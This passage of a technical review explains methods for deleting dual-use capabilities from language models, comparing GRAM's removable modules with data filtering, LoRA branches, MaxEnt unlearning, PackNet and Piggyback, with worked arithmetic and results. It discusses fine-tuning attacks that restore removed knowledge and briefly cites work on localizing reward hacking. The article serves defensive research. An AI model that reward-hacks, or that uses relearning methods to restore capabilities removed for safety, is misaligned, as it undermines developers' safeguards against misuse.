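where tᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. In the version with 800 million weights, the core has 6,400 neurons per layer and each module has 640, which comes to 49 million weights per module across the network. The training data decides which blocks run and which ones learn:

| Batch of data | Blocks in the forward pass | Blocks that learn |
|---|---|---|
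| General text | Core, sometimes with one random module | Core |
| Virology text | Core and virology module | Virology module, sometimes with the core |

The developer chooses three settings. One is the sampling factor, which controls how often training samples a subject's data. This matters when that data is a tiny share of the total.

Auxiliary spread is the probability that the core also learns from a virology batch. A spread of 0.3 leaves about 0.23 of a skill in the core and a spread of 1 leaves half, by the same arithmetic as for missing labels in the two-weight network. A spread of 0 would leave nothing there, but the core would miss what virology text could teach it about language in general. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simplified account in which the general weights are always frozen for such text, but in the main experiment on dual-use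 subjects, those weights learned from half of the batches.

Core robustness is the probability that a random module is on while the core learns from general text. If the probability is 0, the core isn't trained to work alongside a module, but if it is 1, the core comes to depend on having one, which is the co-adaptation that Ghosal and colleagues found.

### The compute ratio

A gap of 0.1 in loss can represent a lot of training on one subject and very little on another. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into a compute ratio. They train a baseline, an ordinary model that learns from all the data, and fit a curve to its loss on one subject as training proceeds:

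L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. They then use the curve to find the step at which the baseline had the same loss as the tested model, and divide it by the step for the baseline's final loss. A ratio of 1 means the model has the same loss as the finished baseline.

Suppose α is 0.1, s₀ is 0 and the baseline finishes 10,000 steps with a virology loss of 3.00. A model without its virology module has a loss of 3.20. The constant A cancels, and the ratio is

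(3.00 / 3.20)^(1/0.1) = 0.9375¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

The baseline had reached a loss of 3.20 after about 5,200 steps. In this invented but plausible example, a ratio of about a half corresponds to a loss only 7% higher, so it doesn't mean that the model has lost half of its knowledge.

These ratios also can't be compared with the 99% biology penalty for SGTM. Shilov and colleagues fitted their curve to finished models of several sizes, while the compute ratio uses one model's losses partway through training, before the final cut in the learning rate lowers them. The ratio therefore probably overstates how much compute a shorter run that included this cut would need to match a weakened model.

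### Forgetting a topic in children's stories

The first test used a model with 26 million weights and about 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics got modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The other 44 formed the core data. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models, one on the core data alone and four on the core data plus one topic.

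With every module off, GRAM had almost the same compute ratios as the model trained on core data alone:

| Stories | Filtered model | GRAM, all modules off |
|---|---|---|
| Core topics | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Across all five configurations, GRAM averaged 0.94 on core topics, compared with 0.96 for filtering, and 0.95 on retained topics, again compared with 0.96.

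Scores on the forgotten topics stay far above zero because predicting a story about aliens mostly takes knowledge of grammar, common words and how children's stories tend to go, which the 44 core topics also teach. The filtered model never trained on the alien stories and still scores 0.69 on them, so 0.69 is roughly the score to expect from complete removal. Stories about bygone eras are apparently so similar to the rest that leaving them out of training makes little difference.

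One sample story opens with a boy called Samuel hearing a strange whirring outside his home. GRAM continued it with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

In the story model, raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04 but also raised the ratio on forgotten topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With core robustness at 0, the core scored 0.98 alone and 0.87 with a module on. Intermediate robustness values brought both scores to about 0.93. At a robustness of 1, the score for the core alone fell to 0.79.

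In separate tests, raising the number of modules from 4 to 20 left the core ratio at about 0.88. DEMix, which has separate experts and no shared core, scored only 0.25 on core topics, because each expert had to learn basic language from its own share of the data.

### Four dual-use subjects

The larger test trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Each of four subjects added 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The data for virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity came from research papers. The fourth subject was code in Lisp, a family of programming languages, which stood in for specialised code such as a company's private software. The core data included general scientific papers in the same format, so that a model trained without the virology papers would lack knowledge of virology but still be familiar with the format.

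Roland and colleagues compared GRAM mainly with filtering, LoRA branches and MaxEnt. For the LoRA branches, they trained a model on core data, froze it, and then trained a separate adapter for each subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens when it reads forget text.

Each method had to produce five versions of the model, one with none of the four subjects and four with one subject each. The table gives average compute ratios. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model on text from the forgotten subjects.

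| Method | Core | Retained subjects | Forgotten subjects | Forgotten, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA branches | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Before fine-tuning, MaxEnt had the lowest score on forgotten subjects, but fine-tuning restored most of the lost performance. Relearning tests have found the same pattern with other post-hoc methods. More recently, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the internals of models that others had modified to forget cybersecurity and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

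GRAM's removal was close to filtering's but slightly less resistant to fine-tuning, which raised GRAM's ratio by 0.09, compared with 0.05 for filtering and LoRA branches. The gap in the final column is larger than the reported margins of error. A little knowledge of each subject had presumably reached the core, since the core learned from half of the batches.

The filtered models' low score on retained subjects is odd, because they trained on the same 40 million tokens as the baseline. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four subjects, which can help one another. A difference in training procedure seems at least as likely an explanation. Large models add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. The baseline mixed different kinds of data within an update, while the other models below 5 billion weights did not. When the researchers trained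 an ordinary 200-million-weight model on all the data without mixing, its ratio on the specialised text was only 0.76. They gave GRAM a higher sampling factor, 3 or 4, to compensate. The result therefore isn't good evidence that models learn a subject better with modules than with filtering.

GRAM's clearer advantage is that it needs one training run to produce all five versions, while filtering needs five full runs. The GRAM model also has about 1 billion weights in total, while the five filtered models have 4 billion between them. The size of the advantage depends on how many versions the developer wants. A company that needed only a public model and a trusted one would need one training run instead of two.

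### Why LoRA branches remove so well

LoRA branches took no more compute to train than GRAM and removed slightly more knowledge. This is because detaching an adapter leaves the frozen model underneath, which is a filtered model trained only on core data. Detaching one of the unlearning adapters described earlier brings the knowledge back instead.

Some of the LoRA branches' training budget went into the adapters, so the base model had less training on core data and was slightly worse at everything. This probably explains the branches' lower ratio on forgotten subjects, rather than their having removed more than filtering did.

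The low-rank adapters were also large enough for the data. They had the same number of weights as GRAM's modules, which gave them a rank of about 128. By Thinking Machines Lab's rough estimate, an adapter of that size can hold more than twice the information that 40 million tokens require. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets and a single pass over them favour LoRA, and that LoRA might fall behind with more training on each subject.

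They also tried using a separate, fully fine-tuned copy of the core model as the branch for each subject. At 800 million weights, these copies did about as well as LoRA branches but required storing a whole model per subject. In the story test, full copies scored 1.03 on retained topics and 0.72 on forgotten ones, compared with 0.93 and 0.69 for LoRA branches.

In an experiment with 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues rebuilt GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and the branches' adapters as small fully connected blocks. Swapping the type of module changed the results very little, but the two training methods still produced clearly different results. Low rank therefore matters little in this comparison. The important difference is that GRAM's removable weights are present while the core is learning, whereas the branches' are added afterwards.

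The case for GRAM over LoRA has weakened since the first version of the paper. According to an earlier abstract, which covered models with up to 2 billion weights, the method, then called GR-MoE, preserved capabilities better than LoRA. By July 2026, LoRA matched GRAM in the main test when the adapters were trained on a tuned mix of data.

### Half the labels missing

With LoRA branches, unlabelled virology papers go into the core data, so the base model learns virology from them before any adapter exists. Detaching the adapter later cannot remove that knowledge. A filtered model also learns virology from the unlabelled papers. In GRAM, the virology module is already present when the model trains on an unlabelled paper, so the module can absorb part of what the model learns from it.

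To test this, Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels from a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA branches treated unlabelled text as core data. GRAM switched on every module for it and let the whole network learn. These are the compute ratios with all four subjects removed:

| Method | Core | Forgotten subjects | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
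| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA branches | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Hiding half the labels made filtering and LoRA branches nearly useless. GRAM still removed a good deal of the targeted capability, even though the core could learn from every unlabelled paper. Cloud and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues found the same ordering with missing labels, but on less realistic subjects.

GRAM's lead over filtering shrinks from 0.25 to 0.09 after fine-tuning, so much of what it removed was easy to recover. Part of SGTM's forgetting of biology was similarly superficial. Some of GRAM's lead also came from adapting it to the test. Roland and colleagues found they had to shrink each module from 10% to 1.25% of the width of the baseline's fully connected layers to get good performance, and they raised the sampling factor to 3 or 4.

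The GRAM paper proposes absorption as the explanation, but lists whether this will hold up under direct study as an open question. The labels were also missing at random, as in the bilingual test of SGTM, so the experiment gives little evidence of how GRAM would perform when labels are missing systematically.

### Several modules at once

Four modules allow 16 combinations of subjects, but GRAM never trains with more than one labelled subject's module on. To see whether the modules work together anyway, Roland and colleagues switched on all four in the 800-million-weight model:

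| Text | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all modules | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

GRAM lost 0.06 on core text, so its modules do not combine perfectly, but the LoRA model got much worse at both virology and general text. The LoRA model's decline looks like the interference between adapters that O-LoRA and InfLoRA try to prevent. GRAM's core had at least been trained on general text with different modules attached.

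The finding matters most for a trusted user who needs every subject. Training one more LoRA adapter on two or more subjects together might solve the problem, using little compute compared with pretraining. The comparison didn't include such an adapter, or adapters with an orthogonality constraint.

With only virology on, scores in the other domains vary widely, which the average ratio hides. Lisp falls almost to zero because little else in the training data resembles it. A model without the cybersecurity module still scores 0.76 on cybersecurity papers, since it was trained on plenty of ordinary code and web pages about computers. Roland and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with useful ones for any method to separate, including filtering. The cybersecurity result suggests this is already a practical problem, though we can't tell from loss on research papers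 whether the remaining capability includes anything an attacker could use.

Modules can be partly on. Raising t gradually from 0 to 1 improved performance on the module's subject and barely changed core performance. LoRA adapters behaved the same way.

### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, giving each about 20 tokens of core data per weight and keeping the four subjects at 1% of the core data. They report one configuration, in which the model keeps virology and loses the other three subjects. These are average ratios on those three:

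| Weights | Filtering | GRAM | LoRA | Filtering, fine-tuned | GRAM, fine-tuned | LoRA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

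GRAM and LoRA stay close to filtering at every size, and all three forget more as models grow. The researchers suggest that a small model improves on nuclear physics mainly by learning general language, which it can get from core data. A larger model has already learned general language and improves by learning physics, which a filtered model cannot do. Most of the increase in forgetting happens below 2 billion weights, and the two largest sizes were each trained only once.

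The fine-tuned columns look more encouraging than they should. At every model size, the attack used the same 512 passages per subject, or about 0.5 million tokens. That was 22% of the text on the subject in the smallest model's original training data, but 0.2% in the largest's. An attacker with a fixed amount of text will recover a smaller share of what a bigger model would have learned, so the improvement with scale partly reflects a relatively weaker attack, as Roland and colleagues say. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with nearly 600 times as much text. Nobody has reported attacking a GRAM model with that much.

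The ratios are also relative to a baseline that improves with model size, whereas the risk of misuse depends on absolute ability. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models are still better, in absolute terms, at the subjects they were supposed to lose.

GRAM's virology score of 1.51 at 5 billion weights is an artefact of the sampling settings. The score suggests that GRAM trained on virology for about 50% longer than the baseline. The researchers had switched to mixing different kinds of data within each update, but they left the sampling factor at the high value that compensated for the old procedure. They expect a lower value to bring the score back near 1.

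### Use and follow-up since July 2026

Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will. Building it into a large company's training system would take considerable work. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, mentioned modular training as a possibly promising way to make open-weights models safer. A developer could delete the dangerous modules before publishing the weights, so nobody who downloaded the weights could switch those modules back on.

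No independent group appears to have replicated the results yet. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan developed a similar method, NULLs, at about the same time, but it isolates many individual facts instead of a few broad subjects. *EMO* (Wang, 2026) describes a model made of many small experts, in which groups of experts come to specialise in domains such as mathematics or code without anyone assigning them. That could help where labels are scarce, but a developer who wants to delete virology needs to know in advance that it will have its own group.

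The most important open question in practice is how later training affects the separation between core and modules. After pretraining, companies train their models to follow instructions and to earn rewards, which could either strengthen that separation or undo it. Ward and colleagues' GRAFT method shows that routing can work at this stage, though Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) caution in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that they used only small models and simple monitors. GRAFT also starts from an ordinary pretrained model, so it doesn't show whether a GRAM model's modules would still be separable after instruction training.

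A reader of the forum version of the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether removal will remain useful once models can work out missing knowledge or learn it from text that users supply. Someone replied that it will, because a company can monitor users' prompts and because supplying a whole subject that way takes a lot of computation. Monitoring is a reasonable defence for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it doesn't protect a published model, whose users can supply any text they like.

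## What deleting a task's weights does under each method

Deleting a task's weights has different effects under PackNet, Piggyback and gradient routing, depending on which data shaped the remaining weights and whether other tasks were trained to rely on the deleted ones. Deleting LoRA branches removed virology capability about as well as data filtering did, because the frozen model beneath them had never trained on labelled virology papers.

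### PackNet: only the last task comes out cleanly

The four-weight PackNet layer from earlier ended with the weights (2.1, 0.7, 1.4, −0.5). Task 1 owns w1 and w3, task 2 owns w2, and task 3 owns w4. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), setting one task's weights to zero gives these outputs:

```
weights set to zero      task 1   task 2   task 3
none                      3.5      4.2      3.7
w4 (owned by task 3)      3.5      4.2      4.2
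w2 (owned by task 2)      3.5      3.5      3.0
w1, w3 (owned by task 1)  0        0.7      0.2
```

Deleting task 3 restores the layer exactly as it was at the end of task 2, so tasks 1 and 2 work as before. Deleting task 2 also changes task 3's output, and deleting task 1 damages all three tasks. This happens because Mallya and Lazebnik save storage by having every later task also use the weights that earlier tasks have claimed. A complete deletion must also remove the task's output layer and the labels on its weights, because the labels record which weights survived pruning for that task.

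Deleting w2 doesn't remove everything that task 2's data contributed. If the correct output for task 3 is 3.7, training had to set w4 to 3.7 − 3.5 − w2, or 0.2 − w2. Anyone who knows the correct output can calculate from w4 = −0.5 that w2 was 0.7. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the remaining weights still contain information about task 2.

Deleting task 2 exactly requires returning the network to its state at the end of task 1 and learning task 3 again. This requires task 3's data, which may no longer be available in continual learning. In a sequence of N tasks, deleting task k this way means relearning the N − k tasks that came after it.

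A developer who expects to delete a capability should therefore teach it last. But Mallya and Lazebnik advise adding the hardest or least related task first, because later tasks have fewer free weights. A specialised subject such as virology could easily be both the hardest task and the one most likely to need deleting.

Winning SubNetworks reduces the problem slightly because each task selects which earlier weights to use. If task 3's mask leaves out w2, deleting w2 has no effect on task 3. But nothing in the method keeps the mask from including w2 if w2 is useful for task 3.

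### Deleting from the middle of a sequence

*Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) describes a robotic system that learns from one surgeon after another. Months later, someone asks for a patient's data to be removed. By then, later tasks may have reused the weights that the patient's data shaped.

Their method, LwU, scores each weight twice, by its average squared gradient on the data to keep and on the data to delete. It divides each score by a threshold, so that a score above 1 counts as important. A weight belongs to one side if its score there is above 1 and is also at least a set multiple of its score on the other side. Here are four invented weights, with a multiple of 2:

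```
            score on       score on
            data to keep   data to delete   treatment
weight 1        2.0            0.5          protect
weight 2        0.4            3.0          reset, then reuse for new tasks
weight 3        2.0            1.8          contested
weight 4        0.5            0.3          use for new tasks
```

In the PackNet layer, w2 would probably be contested, since tasks 2 and 3 both rely on it. LwU changes contested weights to raise the loss on the data to delete. It first removes from each update the part that lies along the gradient of the loss on the data to keep. This leaves the loss on that data almost unchanged if the step is small enough, but that isn't guaranteed for larger changes.

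LwU then repairs the model by distillation from a copy saved before the deletion. Vahedifar and colleagues hide the deleted classes from the copy's predictions, but acknowledge that its predictions among the other classes still reflect the deleted data. LwU's scores have the same weakness as SalUn's, because a weight can have a small gradient on data the network has already learned well. LwU is therefore post-hoc unlearning and, unlike deleting PackNet's last task, is not exact. Vahedifar and colleagues report that it matches or beats the strongest baselines for both continual learning and unlearning.

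### Piggyback: the mask goes and the backbone stays

Suppose a Piggyback backbone has the weights (2.0, −0.3, 1.5, 0.1), the same values the PackNet layer had before any pruning. Task 1 uses the backbone without a mask, task 2 uses the mask (1, 0, 1, 1), and task 3 uses the mask (1, 1, 0, 1). For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the outputs for tasks 1, 2 and 3 are 3.3, 3.6 and 1.8.

Deleting task 2's mask leaves the outputs of tasks 1 and 3 at exactly 3.3 and 1.8. Piggyback trains each mask separately on the same frozen weights, so the developer can delete added tasks in any order. Task 1 can't be deleted this way because it has no mask, and removing it would mean changing the backbone that every other task uses.

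Deleting a mask removes whatever training stored in it, which can be a lot, as the results with random backbones show. But all four backbone weights remain. If they already contained features useful for task 2, anyone with some of task 2's data can train a new mask over them.

### LoRA: separate adapters and summed adapters

If each task has its own adapter on a frozen matrix W₀ and the system uses one adapter at a time, the developer can delete tasks in any order. Detaching an adapter leaves exactly W₀, but if the adapter has been merged into W₀, undoing the merge requires a saved copy of the adapter.

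O-LoRA and InfLoRA instead leave all adapters active, so each one trains on top of those before it. In the earlier example with two weights, the first adapter contributed (2, 1) and the second (0, −4), for a total of (2, −3). Removing the second adapter restores (2, 1) and the correct answer to the first task. Removing the first leaves (0, −4), which changes the prediction for the second task from −1 to −4.

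The second adapter in this example fully meets InfLoRA's condition, which prevents a new adapter from changing the outputs for old inputs. But an old adapter can still contribute to the outputs for new inputs. Summed adapters therefore have the same limitation as PackNet, and only the most recent one can be deleted without risk of affecting other tasks.

### Why deletion is approximate under gradient routing

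With gradient routing, the removable part of the network is present while the rest learns, so blocking the gradients of forget data from the rest doesn't fully separate the two parts. Take the network y = (a + b)x, where a is the removable weight. Under squared error, a retain example with input 1 and correct answer t gives b the gradient 2(a + b − t). This gradient depends on a, which forget data has shaped, so forget data also affects how b learns from retain data.

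Setting a to 0 whenever the network processes retain data changes this gradient to 2(b − t), which does not depend on a. SGTM does this for labelled retain data. If every document had a trusted label, SGTM would have no unlabelled group, and forget data could not affect the retain weights through any gradient. Deletion would then leave exactly the network that training on the retain data alone would have produced. The same is true of GRAM if the core never learns from specialised text and never runs with a module while learning from general text.

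*Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents MoME, a system of this kind for recognising people and vehicles across different cameras. In each training step, the core first learns from the people to keep, with the removable branch switched off. The core is then frozen while the branch learns from everyone. Switching the branch off leaves a core that never received a gradient from the people to forget.

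Even then, data can affect the core in other ways. Batch normalisation updates its running averages without a gradient, so Chen and colleagues say these averages must be frozen in networks that rely on them. Shared optimiser settings could also let data affect the core. For example, if training scales down all gradients when their combined size is too large, a large gradient in the branch would also shrink the core's update.

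Gradient routing is therefore approximate partly by choice, trading some exactness for other benefits. SGTM lets unlabelled data train the whole network, and GRAM sometimes trains the core on virology text or runs it with a module attached.

The 2024 version of gradient routing has fewer protections, so its models needed repair after deletion. Cloud and colleagues recommend training models in a way that minimizes the harm from deletion. When they routed to attention heads instead of fully connected neurons, deletion greatly reduced performance on retain data.

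The separation can also fade during training. In their grid-world experiment, Cloud and colleagues replaced the trained gate that chose between the agent's two experts with a fixed equal mixture. Without this gate, gradient routing still made the experts specialise early on, but on average the effect disappeared over time.

### What an exact deletion guarantees

Let D₀ be the data that trained the base, meaning the network that remains after deletion, and let T be the training procedure. An exact deletion returns

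θ = T(D₀)

For PackNet's last task, D₀ covers all the earlier tasks, and T includes pruning. For Piggyback and separate LoRA adapters, D₀ is the data that trained the backbone. Filtering with the same procedure and labels also produces T(D₀), so an exact deletion removes neither more nor less than filtering would have.

Deletion meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal if D₀ contains no information about the answer to be removed. If D₀ includes some of the forget data, because nobody labelled it or the base came from ordinary pretraining, deletion leaves a network trained on that data. Chen and colleagues note that their switch cannot remove a person whose images were already used to train the core.

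A developer can therefore undo a task's training exactly and still not remove the capability. If a developer fine-tunes a language model on virology papers with LoRA, detaching the adapter restores the original model exactly, but that model may already contain a good deal of virology knowledge from its pretraining text.

Even if D₀ contains no forget data, the model may still have the capability. Chen and colleagues retrained a recognition model without any images of one person, number 208. Given an image of that person, the model still ranked another image of the same person first 96.8% of the time, because it had learned how to match anyone from images of other people. This result may satisfy someone who wants their data removed, but it would not satisfy a developer who wants the model to be unable to recognise person 208.

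### Forget data hidden in the base

In the network y = (a + b)x, let b be the base and a the removable weight. The skill to remove is producing 1 for an input of 1. Suppose the base's training data includes unlabelled examples of this skill. With PackNet or LoRA, the base trains first, so b reaches 1. When the labelled examples arrive, the error is already zero, so training does not change a. Deleting a then leaves the output at 1.

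This is the reverse of absorption, because the base learns the skill first and leaves nothing for the removable region to learn. In the earlier gradient routing calculation, where half of the forget data was unlabelled, b reached only 0.33.

Experiments show an effect in the same direction as in the toy network. When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, the compute ratio on forgotten subjects was 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA branches, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. They note that this is consistent with earlier gradient routing work by Cloud and colleagues and by Shilov and colleagues. PackNet and Piggyback would presumably do about as badly as LoRA branches in this test, because their bases also learn normally from every unlabelled example.

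Chen and colleagues tested whether an audit can find such data. They trained control models whose core had learned from some of the people it was supposed to exclude. For each person, they compared the model's loss with the losses of similar models not trained on that person's data. When 14 of 676 people (about 2%) were hidden in the core's data, they could not detect the problem from the average over everyone, but ranking people by how unusually low their loss was put all 14 in the top 15. They could detect it from the average only once about 5% were hidden.

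An audit like this can catch mistakes in handling known forget data, such as a person on the deletion list whose images stayed in the training set. It doesn't solve the labelling problem, because the auditor needs to know which people or documents to check. The unlabelled virology papers in the GRAM experiment represent forget data that nobody has identified.

### Which weights each method can reach

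The methods also differ in what they allow a task to learn. PackNet lets a new task set the free weights to any values and keeps the other weights fixed. The possible changes form a coordinate subspace, in which some entries can take any value and the rest must be zero. In a 4096 by 4096 layer with half its weights free, this subspace has 8,388,608 dimensions. If PackNet then prunes 75% of the new weights, the task keeps 2,097,152 of them.

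Piggyback can only produce masked copies of the backbone. The same layer has 16,777,216 weights, so it has 2 to the power of 16,777,216 possible masks, but each mask either keeps a weight at its original value or sets it to zero.

LoRA can add any matrix of rank at most r to a weight matrix. For rank 16, the set of these possible changes has 130,816 dimensions, 256 fewer than the adapter's 131,072 numbers, because different adapters can produce the same change. For example, doubling B and halving A leaves their product the same.

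None of these sets contains the others. Take the matrix used earlier to illustrate masks, with 2 and −1 in its top row and 0.5 and 3 in its bottom row. The table compares training only the two diagonal weights (as PackNet would if only those were free), masking the matrix, and adding a rank-1 adapter:

| Change to the matrix | Diagonal weights only | Mask | Rank-1 adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the top-right weight to zero | No | Yes | Yes |
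| Set both diagonal weights to zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add 1 to both diagonal weights | Yes | No | No |
| Add 0.1 to every weight | No | No | Yes |

Gradient routing limits which weights each group of data can change. It doesn't limit the final weights, because the training data as a whole can change every weight. In SGTM, a labelled forget document can change only the forget weights, which form a coordinate subspace, while an unlabelled document can change any weight.

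These sets affect how well a task can be learned, but they don't determine whether deletion is exact. Deleting a mask, an adapter or a block of free weights is exact if the base is frozen and no later task builds on what is deleted. When Roland and colleagues swapped low-rank and fully connected modules between GRAM and the branches, the results changed very little.

### Storage for one layer

At 16 bits per weight, a 4096 by 4096 layer takes up 32 MiB (1 MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). A binary mask for the layer needs one bit per weight, so it takes up 2 MiB.

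A LoRA adapter of rank r has 8,192r numbers at 2 bytes each, or 16r KiB. A rank-16 adapter needs 256 KiB, an eighth of the mask's 2,048 KiB. The two are the same size at rank 128, and the mask is smaller at higher ranks.

PackNet stores the new weights inside the layer itself, so its only extra cost is the labels. These are the totals for several numbers of added tasks, with task 1 in the original layer:

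| Added tasks | PackNet labels | Piggyback masks | Rank-16 adapters | Rank-128 adapters | Full copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 MiB | 2 MiB | 0.25 MiB | 2 MiB | 32 MiB |
| 3 | 4 MiB | 6 MiB | 0.75 MiB | 6 MiB | 96 MiB |
| 15 | 8 MiB | 30 MiB | 3.75 MiB | 30 MiB | 480 MiB |

The storage for PackNet's labels grows slowly, but by the fifteenth added task the layer would have very few free weights. Fifteen rank-16 adapters take less space than the labels and leave the layer's own weights available to every task.

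Gradient routing needs no mask after training because the developer already knows which region to delete. SGTM reserves part of the existing network, while GRAM adds modules. A module with a tenth as many weights as this layer would take about 3.2 MiB, which is more than a Piggyback mask, and it has to be there from the start of training.

A developer with enough storage can also make the removable part as flexible as a second model. MoME does this by starting its final branch from the difference between the original model's weights and the core's. Adding the whole difference to the core restores the original model, and removing it leaves the core. The branch takes about as much storage as a second copy of the matrices it changes. Smaller masks and adapters take less space but limit what the removable part can learn.

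### How Cloud and colleagues classify the methods

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Cloud and colleagues describe PackNet as alternating between pruning, which frees some weights, and gradient routing, which sends the new task's gradients to those weights. They add that other methods that freeze weights during fine-tuning fit the same description. They don't classify LoRA, but by the same reasoning LoRA routes a task's gradients to the adapter.

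Piggyback fits if the scores used to compute its masks count as network parameters, because each task's data updates only that task's scores.

The appendix wrongly describes Piggyback's masks as additive. Mallya and colleagues define them as multiplying the weights, so the layer computes (W ⊙ m)x. For a weight of 0.9, a mask entry of 0 gives 0 and an entry of 1 gives 0.9. An additive mask would give 0.9 and 1.9. The description fits LoRA better, because an adapter adds a change to W. The error doesn't affect the argument that training a mask is a form of routing.

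Cloud and colleagues see the main difference as whether the developer chooses where learning happens. With gradient routing, the developer assigns data to a region in advance. PackNet frees the smallest weights, and Piggyback learns which weights to mask during training. LoRA falls in between, since the developer chooses which matrices to adapt and at what rank, while training usually determines the directions of the update.

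This difference matters less for labelled tasks. PackNet chooses the weights itself, but it records the choice, so the developer knows which weights belong to task 3. Unlabelled data is a bigger problem. A region for the capability can absorb what the network learns from that data only if the region exists while the rest of the network is still learning, and PackNet creates it only after the earlier tasks are finished.

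This is why Cloud and colleagues say that PackNet would need a filtered and ordered dataset. To make virology removable, the developer would have to remove every virology document from the general text, train on the rest, prune the network, and only then train on virology. Any virology document left in the general text would put virology knowledge into weights that later tasks share.

Cloud and colleagues call this impossible for all the problems in their paper. That is true of their grid-world agent, which produces its own training episodes and often gets no label for them, but it is too strong for the story experiment with complete labels. They trained a filtered model on those stories, so they could also have trained PackNet on the ordinary stories first and the forest stories last.

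They also describe Piggyback as suitable only for fine-tuning, because it needs a trained network. However, masks can also learn tasks over random weights, as SupSup and Piggyback's own random-backbone test show, though Piggyback's accuracy is much lower that way. With random weights, D₀ is empty, so deleting the mask and the output layer would remove everything the task's data taught. But such a base has no general abilities to keep, which is an obstacle to using this for capability removal.

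### The methods side by side

| Method | What deletion leaves | Effect on other tasks | Forget data hidden in the base | Who chooses the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet, last task | The network before that task, exactly | None | Remains | Pruning, by size |
| PackNet, earlier task | A network with gaps | Damages every later task | Remains | Pruning, by size |
| Piggyback | The backbone, exactly | None | Remains | Mask training |
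| LoRA, one adapter at a time | The base, exactly | None | Remains | Developer chooses the matrices, training the directions |
| LoRA, summed adapters | The base and the other adapters | Can change later tasks | Remains | As above |
| Gradient routing | Roughly a filtered model | Some damage unless training prepares for deletion | Partly moves to the deleted region | Developer |

No published experiment appears to compare PackNet or Piggyback with gradient routing for capability removal. Cloud and colleagues discuss how the methods compare but don't test them against each other. Roland and colleagues cite PackNet, Piggyback and HAT but don't test them, because these methods were designed for tasks that arrive in sequence, while GRAM has all its data at once. They consider LoRA one of the most relevant methods from continual learning. Vahedifar and colleagues include Winning SubNetworks among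 their baselines, but only for learning new tasks.

This part of the comparison therefore rests on argument. The claims about exact deletion are secure because they follow from which weights each algorithm can change. The prediction that PackNet and Piggyback would fail on hidden forget data is also well supported, because they share the relevant feature with LoRA branches, which is that the base finishes training before the removable part exists. Only an experiment could show how well either method would learn a specialised subject in a language model, or how much PackNet's pruning would reduce general ability.
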